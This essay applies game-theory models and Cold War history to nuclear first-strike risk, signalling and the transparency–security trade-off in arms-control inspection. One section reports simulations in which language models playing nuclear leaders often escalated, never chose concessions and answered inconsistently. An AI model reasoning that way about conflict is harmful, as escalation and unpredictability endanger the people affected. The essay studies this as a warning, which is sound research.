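| President's view of a nuclear hit | Lagging state waits | Lagging state launches on warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as bad as losing the territory | 0.55 | −2.2 |
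| 20 times as bad | −0.2 | −11.2 |

An attack is better than an even split only in the top left cell. In the other three cases, the president would rather concede the whole territory than attack. Even the more willing president would prefer an even split to an attack if they thought the chance of launch on warning was just 2 per cent, and would rather concede everything if they thought it was above 20 per cent.

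The lagging state also has to guess whether the president is willing to attack. Suppose it does not intend to launch on warning, the president knows this, and a nuclear attack would do it 5 units of damage. A willing president will attack unless the lagging state concedes at least 0.55, while an unwilling one would not attack even without a concession. The lagging state does better by conceding 0.55 if it thinks the chance that the president is willing is more than about 9 per cent.

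Both sides can therefore gain by exaggerating their willingness to fight. An unwilling president who seems willing gets 0.55 instead of nothing. A lagging state that would surrender can keep the whole territory if it convinces the president that it would launch. Pimpale considers this two-sided doubt harder to resolve than secrecy about weapons.

### Why signals have to cost something

A state's announcement that it is willing to fight does little to convince an adversary, because a bluffer would say the same thing. Announcements of secret capabilities have the same problem. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk.

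Slantchev (2005) notes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that verbal statements can be somewhat credible when leaders care about their reputation with voters or foreign governments. A government that expects to bargain with its rival again is worse off if it is caught bluffing. Reputation is a weaker reason for honesty when the dispute could end in a disarming strike, because the two states might never bargain as equals again.

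Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of signal that are costly enough to be believed. Leaders can sink costs, which means spending resources they will not get back whatever happens. If a territory is worth $10 billion to a determined government and $2 billion to a half-hearted one, only the determined one would spend $3 billion on military exercises to prove it. Leaders can also tie their own hands by making it worse for themselves to back down later, for instance by publicly promising to stand firm or accepting penalties for breaking a treaty. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a leader would accept twice the risk of nuclear war once backing down became worse, and a public threat could make it worse.

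Sunk costs give the opponent information but do not commit the state to anything. The money is already spent when the leader has to choose between fighting and backing down, so it does not affect the choice.

Slantchev argues that military moves combine both kinds of signal and also change the odds of winning. A state that mobilises troops pays for them whether or not it fights. Mobilising also makes it more likely to win, so fighting becomes more attractive compared with backing down. Earlier research had treated mobilisation mainly as an expense, and concluded that it was too small to reveal much about resolve.

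Uncertainty about how much an opponent wants a territory can lead to a war that neither side intended. A draft of *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2004) gives two numerical examples. A defender holds a territory and decides how large a force to raise without knowing how much a challenger wants the territory. The challenger then either stays out or mobilises, and if it mobilises, the defender either gives in or resists. If war would do the challenger great harm, there is no war, but the defender has a 67 per cent chance of having to give up the territory. About 13 per cent of the challengers who mobilise are bluffing, but the defender never finds out because resisting is too dangerous. If war would do the challenger very little harm, the chance of war is 19 per cent.

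The wars in that example involve challengers who value the territory at between 0.36 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. They want it enough to fight for it but not enough to pay for the larger force that would make the defender give in. If the defender knew that a challenger valued the territory at 0.5, it would spend 0.37 on its forces and the challenger would stay out. Because it doesn't know, it spends 0.25, which is too little to deter this challenger but enough to make the defender prefer fighting to giving in. The size of the challenger's force then reveals exactly how much it wants the territory, but by that point both sides would rather fight than back down.

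### Why raising the alert can alarm an opponent

A lagging state that sends its submarines to sea and its missile trucks out of their garrisons spends money, shows that it is prepared to fight, and becomes better able to retaliate. But it would take the same steps before attacking first, to protect its remaining weapons from the response. The leading state can see the movement but not the reason for it. The more convincingly these steps show a willingness to fight, the less they can reassure an opponent who fears an attack.

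Dispersing the launchers is also dangerous while it is under way. Suppose an attack carries a 5 per cent risk of retaliation while the launchers are in their garrisons and an 87 per cent risk after they have dispersed, as with the weakest attacker in the example with 100 launchers. For the more willing president, attacking is worth 0.55 before the dispersal and −3.55 afterwards. A completed dispersal makes the lagging state much safer, but a president who sees one begin may have only hours left in which a strike would work.

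Slantchev's two examples do not include this pressure to strike first. They give a slight advantage to the side that waits, so the defender never has a reason to attack first, whereas vulnerable nuclear forces give the advantage to the attacker. Slantchev reports that the central claims still hold when striking first is an advantage, but the results become more complicated.

Mobilisation does not make war inevitable, and Slantchev points out that states have often mobilised without fighting. In his model, crises that end peacefully tend to involve larger forces than those that end in war, because one side has raised enough to make the other give up. A lagging state can get much of the protection of mobilising with less of the danger by keeping more submarines and launchers on patrol all year. This is expensive, but it avoids sudden movements that the leading state might misread and doesn't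 give that state a last chance to strike before the launchers disperse.

### Letting a machine decide

The lagging state's threat to launch on warning is hard to believe because its leaders might destroy their own country by responding to a false alarm. They could make the threat more credible by giving up the choice of whether to launch. Schelling compared brinkmanship to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

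Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether an automated nuclear launch system could have this effect. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, then threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO has done so. In some versions Putin keeps control of the launch decision, and in others an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft.

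They ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in 2023 and on about 1,060 more in 2024. For the 2024 sample, they removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the effect. They then gave the milder wording to 117 Members of Parliament, who read both versions of the explicit threat.

In the sample of 800, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent when Putin would decide. With the milder wording, members of the public still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to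 defy it was not statistically significant.

The politicians reacted differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought that such a system would help them justify to voters a decision to back down. The experiment also showed a drawback of making threats, because members of the public who read an explicit nuclear threat became more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament.

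These results concern a state using nuclear threats to protect a conquest, but the same reasoning applies to a lagging state trying to deter a disarming strike. If the president in the example were certain that a machine would launch on warning, an attack would be worth −2.2 at best. But Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real opponent would have to find this out, and the lagging state could display a launch computer while secretly leaving it disconnected, so the president would be unsure about the machine's settings instead of the leaders' resolve.

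If the machine really is on, an error could start a nuclear war. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during a false alarm, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors. An automated system would have nobody to make that judgment. If it had a 2 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in ten years would be about 18 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that such a system would have little real data on nuclear war to learn from.

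The Soviet Union's Perimeter system had more safeguards. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, then checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it detected an explosion and could not reach the leadership, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A false radar signal alone would not have met these conditions. But a lagging state that expects to lose nearly all its missiles in the first attack would get less deterrence from a system that waits for explosions, so it has a reason to choose a more dangerous trigger that does not wait.

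*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Keeping these pledges would reduce the risk of an accidental launch, but each side would still have to guess what the other's leaders would decide.

### Wargames and worst-case planning

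Pimpale suggests that the leading and lagging states could hold joint wargames to explore how each would behave in different scenarios. The games could reveal misunderstandings, such as one side interpreting the other's routine dispersal as preparation for an attack. They would reveal less about how willing each side is to fight, because a team that wants a better treaty has an incentive to play ruthlessly and loses nothing by doing so.

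Wargames without the opponent in the room may be more informative. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series in which military officers, government officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this option launched a nuclear attack, although the players had nothing real at stake.

Pimpale also suggests that both states negotiate as if the leading state would strike and the lagging state would retaliate fully. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) provides some theoretical support for this. It considers all bargaining procedures in which either state can reject a settlement and fight. If the states know the odds of winning and are unsure only about how much the other minds the costs of war, at least one such procedure always keeps the peace. An arbitrator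 could offer each state a share of what is in dispute equal to its chance of winning, and neither could gain by fighting. If the leading state had an 80% chance of winning, it would get 80%.

However, a settlement that is certain to keep the peace must give a state the same share on average however willing it is to fight. If states that seemed more willing got more, less willing states would imitate them, and only a risk of war could deter this. Planning for the worst case meets this condition, because neither side's terms depend on what it claims about its intentions.

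Fey and Ramsay also find that uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with than uncertainty about resolve. If the expected losses from war are small enough and neither state is sure of the other's strength, no procedure that relies on voluntary agreements can rule out war. This complicates Pimpale's ranking of the two problems, because although a state may find it harder to prove its resolve than its capabilities, negotiators can more easily write a treaty that does not depend on resolve than one that does not depend on capabilities.

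In the example, assuming a willing president and a certain launch on warning makes an attack worth −2.2, so both states prefer an even split. The president does not have to find this assumption likely, because even a 2 per cent chance of launch on warning was enough to make the even split better than attacking. Basing military orders on the assumption would be riskier, because commanders who expect an attack at any moment would raise their alert levels and prepare to launch quickly, which could frighten the other side into doing the same.

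Pimpale acknowledges that the assumption is less convincing for extremely self-destructive weapons. A lagging state might threaten to set off cobalt bombs, which produce long-lasting radioactive fallout, on its own territory and let the wind carry some of the fallout to the attacker. Most of the fallout would land nearby and kill the lagging state's own citizens, so the leading state might well think the threat was a bluff.

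### AI models of leaders

Pimpale's last suggestion, labelled "extremely speculative" in the essay, is to train an AI on each relevant leader's behaviour and use it to predict what they would do. Nobody has shown that this would work in a nuclear crisis, but there is some evidence about how language models behave when they play leaders.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts and threats as well as strikes, after which the opponent's response could be observed. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of these actions, and after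 18 per cent of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour considerably. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline, in which it was much more willing to use nuclear weapons. The simulation also included random accidents that made an action more aggressive than the player had chosen. Opponents did not know that the escalation was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident escalated an action by GPT-5.2 and once because Gemini chose it.

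The games do not measure how human leaders would respond to nuclear threats. Payne describes the scenarios as "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and game-like victory conditions. Nobody could die, and the instructions gave each leader a personality to play. Even in the same scenario, the results depended heavily on the model. In a dispute over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike. By contrast, no human leader has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, although Payne cautions that 80 years is a short record and that luck may have played a part.

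Using real countries does not solve the problem. Jensen and colleagues gave eight language models 76 escalation scenarios, placed different nuclear-armed states in the same situations, and asked each question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the questions. Seven of the eight chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, but they could also come from stereotypes in the training data.

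Neither study tried to imitate a specific person, and a model trained on one leader's speeches and decisions might do better. But it would have no examples of the most important decision, how to respond to a disarming nuclear strike, because no living leader has faced one. Leaders who knew that an opponent would consult the model could also act tougher in public to influence its predictions. Even if the model were accurate, few leaders would agree to share it, since the opponent could use it to find the smallest concession they would accept.

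### What a treaty could change

A treaty could make some forms of restraint visible by requiring both states to announce large exercises and submarine deployments in advance. An announced dispersal would then look less like preparation for an attack, and an unannounced one would stand out. A state could still announce an exercise as cover for an attack, so notice would help most if the other side had time to respond.

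A treaty could also give leaders more time to decide. Pimpale thinks they need fifteen minutes to respond, and a missile fired from close to shore could arrive sooner than that. If submarines had to stay far enough away that a missile would take twenty-five minutes to arrive, leaders would have ten minutes left over to check a warning. The lagging state would then have less reason to automate its launch or to treat every alarm as real.

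These measures would not reveal whether the president in the example is willing to strike, because a president who plans to attack can obey the rules until the day of the attack. A president who would never attack may also break the rules out of fear.

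## Why inspection can threaten the inspected state

Inspectors can count missiles, visit factories and look inside submarine bases. States have rarely allowed such visits, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because what inspectors see could also help an attacker. A country whose retaliatory force is already vulnerable has the most to lose from revealing this information.

### Attacks on states that are not arming

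A government usually has to choose to build the weapons that would make it stronger, whereas in Powell's model of preventive war, power shifts from one period to the next without such a choice. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines that choice. If a rival can see a build-up begin, and would lose less by attacking than by letting the build-up succeed, it can credibly threaten to attack. The threat makes arming pointless, so the state does not arm and the rival has no reason to attack. Preventive war can therefore happen only when the choice to arm is hard to see, and the rival may then attack a state that is not arming.

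Suppose that a state loses 0.1 by arming but can then take 0.5 from its rival if the rival does nothing. An attack by the rival would stop the build-up, but each state would lose 0.2. A rival that saw the build-up would attack, because losing 0.2 is better than losing 0.5. The arming state would then lose 0.3 in total, so it would not arm.

If the rival can't see what the state is doing, neither side's choice can stay predictable. The state would arm if it were sure the rival would hold back, and the rival would hold back if it were sure the state was not arming. In equilibrium, the state arms 40 per cent of the time and the rival attacks 80 per cent of the time, so three in five attacks hit a state that is not arming. Imperfect detection can prevent this. If the rival would catch more than about 57 per cent of build-ups, the state expects to lose by arming, and the rival can safely wait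 for evidence.

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was an attack of this kind. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but the United States could not tell. Debs and Monteiro think inspections could not have proved that Iraq had no such programmes. Coe and Vaynman disagree. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, settled the matter at modest cost despite an insurgency. They argue that inspectors with permanent access to every suspicious site could have done the same before the war. If they are right, the remaining question is why Iraq would not allow that access.

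### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman built a model to answer this. It has a monitoring state and an arming state, which might build new weapons. In each period they move as follows:

1. The monitoring state either offers a division of whatever the two dispute or takes costly action against the arming state. The action could be an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or a build-up of its own, and it ends the bargaining.
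2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors. It then accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection also starts a conflict.
3. After accepting, the arming state decides whether to invest in new weapons. This costs *k* and has a probability *λ* of producing working weapons in that period.
4. If the investment succeeds, both states know it at once. If it has not succeeded yet, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability *τ*.

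Without a treaty, the arming state keeps inspectors out and builds weapons, and the monitoring state tolerates this, builds weapons too, or attacks. The arming state keeps inspectors out because whatever they learned would help its opponent in a conflict. It is not trying to hide the build-up, which both sides expect.

A treaty would spare both states these costs. The arming state promises not to build the weapons, and the monitoring state offers it better terms in return. If the monitoring state detects cheating, both go back to behaving as they would without a treaty. Let *S* be the surplus that the treaty creates, and let *G* be what the arming state would gain from having the new weapons instead of being caught and punished. As before, *δ* is the value today of receiving 1 a period from now. A treaty without inspectors is possible if

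*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The left side is what the arming state risks by cheating. Under the treaty, that state can receive at most the whole surplus, which it loses if the new weapons work or if the monitoring state catches it cheating. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus the cost of the investment.

Suppose that *δ* is 0.9, arming costs 0.05, the surplus is 1 and the gain from successful arming is 5. If arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.05 = 0.40. The left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*), so the monitoring state must detect at least 38 per cent of attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the right side rises to 0.85 and the required detection rate rises to 93 per cent.

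| Chance that arming succeeds in one period | Gain from success | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 38% |
| 0.15 | 5 | 64% |
| 0.20 | 5 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5 | No rate is high enough |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 31% |

Faster development therefore requires much closer monitoring. If AI halved the time a leading state needed to build a new sensor network, a rival that previously needed to catch only two attempts in five would have to catch nearly all of them. If the two states in the third row checked twice as often, each check would need to catch only about 44 per cent of attempts.

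Reducing the benefit of cheating helps even more, as the last row shows. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the other side has a hundred. Similarly, a treaty that left the lagging state with a large retaliatory force would reduce what the leading state could gain by secretly improving its sensors.

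An agreement to pause AI development could face the same pressure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their most advanced AI but keep adding computing power. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country could advance if it secretly restarted. In Gan's example, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it restarted after two years, so the leader would have less time to respond. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter a secret restart would cost the two countries more than the pause is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

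Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario and include only the resources spent on monitoring. If monitoring also exposed military secrets, an agreement could become unworkable sooner.

### A deal with inspectors

If inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, admitting them would do that state no harm, and they could visit often enough to make detection certain. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible, even over a weapon that would decide the next war. If one state cheated, its rival would know and would respond as quickly as it would have without a treaty. Neither state would be militarily worse off for having signed, and both would avoid the expense of arming and the losses from conflict for as long as they complied.

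The proof in Coe and Vaynman's appendix assumes that each period is short, so a cheater has little chance of success before its rival finds out and responds. The 0.25 row in the table breaks this assumption, because the arming state has a one in four chance of finishing its weapons before anyone can react, in which case even certain detection comes too late. The assumption may also fail for software, which a state might be able to improve and deploy between two inspections.

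Real inspectors learn other things as well. At a base where they are checking for banned missiles, they may see how thick the doors are, how many guards are on duty and which other weapons are there. A treaty with inspectors must therefore satisfy two conditions. The higher detection rate has to deter secret arming, much as in the earlier formula. The inspections must also not make breaking the treaty openly too attractive:

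1 + *δW*ₒ − *k* + *δ*[*λW*ₙ + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*).

Here *W*ₒ is what the monitoring state could get from a conflict by using what its inspectors have learned. *W*ₙ is what the arming state could get from a conflict once it had the new weapons, and *V* is what the arming state gets with no treaty and no inspectors. The right side is the value of all present and future income. No division of the income would satisfy both states if the monitoring state could gain too much by exploiting what it has learned and the arming state could gain too much by expelling the inspectors and building the weapons.

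With *δ* at 0.9, all income is worth 10. Suppose that, without inspections, a conflict is worth 8 to the monitoring state and 1 to the arming state, which leaves the surplus of 1 used above. With the new weapons, a conflict would be worth 6 to the arming state, a gain of 5. If arming has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, the condition holds if *W*ₒ is at most about 8.56. It therefore fails if inspections add more than about 0.56 to what the monitoring state could get by fighting.

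Suppose that the monitoring state's satellites detect 20 per cent of violations, and that inspectors can raise this rate. If each additional 10 percentage points shifts 0.1 of the value of a conflict from the arming state to the monitoring state, any detection rate between about 41 and 76 per cent allows a deal. If each 10 points shifts 0.3, the treaty requires a rate of about 47 per cent, but the arming state is safe only up to about 39 per cent, so no amount of inspection is both sufficient and safe. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

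If arming is faster, so that the arming state has a 20 per cent chance of success per period, the treaty would need much more monitoring and could tolerate much less exposure. Inspections may then add only about 0.06 to what the monitoring state could get by fighting, because the arming state has more to gain from expelling the inspectors and racing ahead.

The trade-off is worse when a weapon is small, quick to build or easy to confuse with something legal, because inspectors then have to look in more places. It is also worse when the weapon is near other secrets. Plants that produce material for nuclear bombs are large and few, and they work slowly. A state could turn that material into a bomb quickly at any of many military bases and pass the work off as ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for extensive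 monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to maintain, because a state that complied might still be punished. A monitoring state that relied on recognition software to find hidden launchers could easily raise false alarms.

### Inspecting launchers and the systems that hunt them

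The lagging state's hidden launchers are an especially hard case because a treaty may need to verify their location, which must stay secret to keep them safe. To check a limit on mobile launchers, inspectors would need to know where the launchers are based and visit them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an article on new technology in arms control, points out that a list of bases for inspectors also serves as a list of targets. It adds that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted.

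According to a top secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite, Moscow's main objection to inspections was military, because access to Soviet territory could reveal more targets and improve an American counterforce strike.

AI could make the same access more dangerous by combining what inspectors see with the other intelligence a state collects. Photographs of launchers taken from a few metres away could help train software to recognise them in satellite images. In the earlier example with 100 launchers, if information from inspections let the weakest attacker destroy 95 per cent of them instead of 90, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 13 to 37 per cent.

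The leading state has different secrets to protect. Suppose a treaty forbids it to track the lagging state's submarines. To check compliance, inspectors might have to examine the leading state's underwater microphones and test which sounds its software can recognise. The lagging state could then learn which pump or propeller was giving its submarines away, and make it quieter. A leading state that wanted those submarines to be safe might accept this, but it would lose a source of warning, and perhaps a method that works against submarines the treaty doesn't cover.

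Inspecting a state's data centres would carry similar risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that inspectors sent only to certify how much computing power a centre has might also learn what security systems protect it.

Equal access could therefore affect the two states very differently. The lagging state can use what it learns about sensors to hide its retaliatory force, but the leading state can use what it learns about launchers to destroy that force. In a version of the model where both states can arm and inspect, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is possible if the trade-off is mild for both states, but not if it is too severe for either.

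States can check compliance without inspections on each other's territory by using their own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. A satellite takes the same pictures with or without a treaty, so a treaty that relies on it exposes nothing new. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* concludes that better remote sensors therefore make more agreements possible.

Satellite monitoring can threaten mobile launchers more than silos. A silo stays where it is, so counting it from orbit makes it no easier to destroy, whereas a mobile launcher survives because satellites lose track of it. Satellites that could reliably find every mobile launcher would make a treaty limit easy to verify, but they would also give the leading state much of what it needs for a disarming strike.

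### Iraq and the interwar negotiations

Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. They chose cases that differ in period, weapons and the kinds of state involved. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Three prominent cases also cannot show how often the trade-off has prevented agreements.

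Iraq is the clearest example. To verify that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the earlier programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.

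Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The recordings are unusually good evidence because the officials had no foreign audience to persuade. American officials generally took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the inspections and avoided the war. This is harder to establish, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended and Washington wanted to remove Saddam, so even a complete search might not have settled the dispute. A lagging state that turned inspectors away to protect its submarines could still face the suspicion that Iraq did.

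Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties had no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Small violations of the weight limits might escape notice, but they would not matter much. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers.

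Inspectors could have checked limits on armies and aircraft. The victors of the First World War had supervised German disarmament closely, and Britain and France thought this had worked. But Germany had lost the war and had little choice. Britain opposed being inspected itself because its military stocks had fallen dangerously low, and it feared that France would find out and stop relying on Britain's promise of protection against Germany. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. Inspection can therefore reveal a state's weaknesses as well as its strengths, and a state may want to hide either, even from friends.

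The naval limits held back spending on large warships for more than a decade, until Germany and Japan abandoned the treaties in the 1930s. Everyone could see the new ships, but that did not stop their construction, because detection deters a state only if it fears the response.

### Cold War negotiations

In 1951 the CIA compared what the United States and the Soviet Union would each learn from inspections. More thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets, so the agency recommended limiting inspections. The Soviet Union apparently did not reject inspections on principle, since it accepted them in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which covered a continent where it had few secrets.

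Public positions are weaker evidence of which inspections a state would accept. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted at home, because it expected Moscow to refuse and be blamed for refusing.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. The plan required extensive inspections, which the Soviets rejected. American officials privately decided that they did not want inspections either, partly because inspectors might learn about American warheads and the devices that help them get past missile defences. In 1972 the two governments signed the SALT I agreements, which limited offensive missile launchers and, in the ABM Treaty, missile defences. Verification relied on national technical means, such as satellites. These could count silos and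 submarines more easily than missiles, so the agreement on offensive forces limited launchers.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute it mainly to changes in the rockets. American satellites had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but analysts could not easily tell the missile and space programmes apart because both used the same rockets and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites.

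If better satellites made SALT I possible, better sensors might make new agreements on AI possible too. If the weapons first had to become recognisable, even excellent sensors may not help to verify limits on software that looks the same in civilian and military use. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, partly because the balance of weapons also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, but by the early 1970s the two were roughly equal.

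The two rounds of negotiations that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 offer a closer comparison, because both dealt with the same missiles. These were smaller than the missiles in silos and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, and the Soviet Union refused. As a deal came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could also visit American factories that worked on stealth aircraft and radar, and the CIA even recommended no inspections at all.

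In the second round, American negotiators asked for continuous monitoring of only one missile factory. A sensor at its gate would identify banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union might still hide some violations, but they thought inspections would catch enough of them. The final treaty also allowed inspectors to visit declared sites at short notice and watch missiles being destroyed.

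The Soviet leadership had also come to see inspection as less dangerous. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, during related talks on conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. They now believed that inspections would embarrass the military without changing the balance of power.

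This supports the theory, because the missiles stayed the same while the inspections became less revealing. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds and wanted better relations with Washington. His government's desire for a treaty may have led it to decide that inspections were safe, and the comparison does not show whether the risk had really fallen.

### Satellites, software and other dual-use technology

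Most technology is dual-use: it has both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect how hard it is to control. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might discover. They applied this argument to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons.

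| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships and aircraft: treaties rely on states' own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: treaties need intrusive inspections, but these expose little else | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no treaties |

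A technology can be dual-use and still be covered by a treaty, as nuclear technology is. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside rather than rely on satellites alone. But they learn little about a country's army or navy from a civilian nuclear plant, and many governments have accepted such visits. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

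Satellites moved from the easiest category for arms control to the hardest. Early military satellites looked and behaved differently from civilian ones, and both kinds did only a few jobs. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections, because American officials thought their own intelligence would detect a violation. In the 1970s spacecraft became better at manoeuvring close to one another, and a vehicle that could approach a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for much more of their work.

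The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, while the United States insisted it was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems. Bad relations were not the only cause of the failures, since the same governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles, in June 1979 while making little progress on satellites.

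A treaty to protect hidden launchers would face a similar problem. A radar satellite that maps floods through cloud can also photograph missile trucks, and other states cannot tell from its orbit how good its image-analysis software is. States also need such satellites to verify other limits. Since New START expired in February, no binding agreement has given the United States and Russia information about each other's strategic forces. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) adds that AI in nuclear command systems is harder to monitor with the inspections and missile-test data that earlier treaties relied on.

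Software is even harder to inspect than satellites. A program that picks vehicles out of radar images could count lorries at a port or find missile launchers in a forest, and an inspector might have to examine its code, training data and test results to tell which it does. The program might also guide drones or choose targets in a conventional war, so this access could reveal weaknesses far beyond the nuclear forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect that attempts to limit military AI will fail even after states understand the technology better.

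The evidence for such a firm prediction is limited. The study scores each technology only as high or low on each property, and just five of the 24 technologies fall into the most difficult group. One of those five, biotechnology, does have a treaty, although states have never been able to verify it properly.

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but makes an exception for superintelligence, arguing that a race to build it would be self-defeating. If governments believed this, they would expect to gain less from cheating, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a smaller gain makes a deal possible with less monitoring. A program that finds submarines is different, because a government could badly want one without fearing a loss of control.

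Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities when they cannot verify who has a technology. But a state can then respond only after the other has broken the rules. This may be tolerable for harassment of satellites, but a response to a disarming strike would come too late to help the victim. Limits on earlier steps, such as a ban on following missile submarines in peacetime, would be more useful, although a submarine's crew would have to notice that they were being followed.

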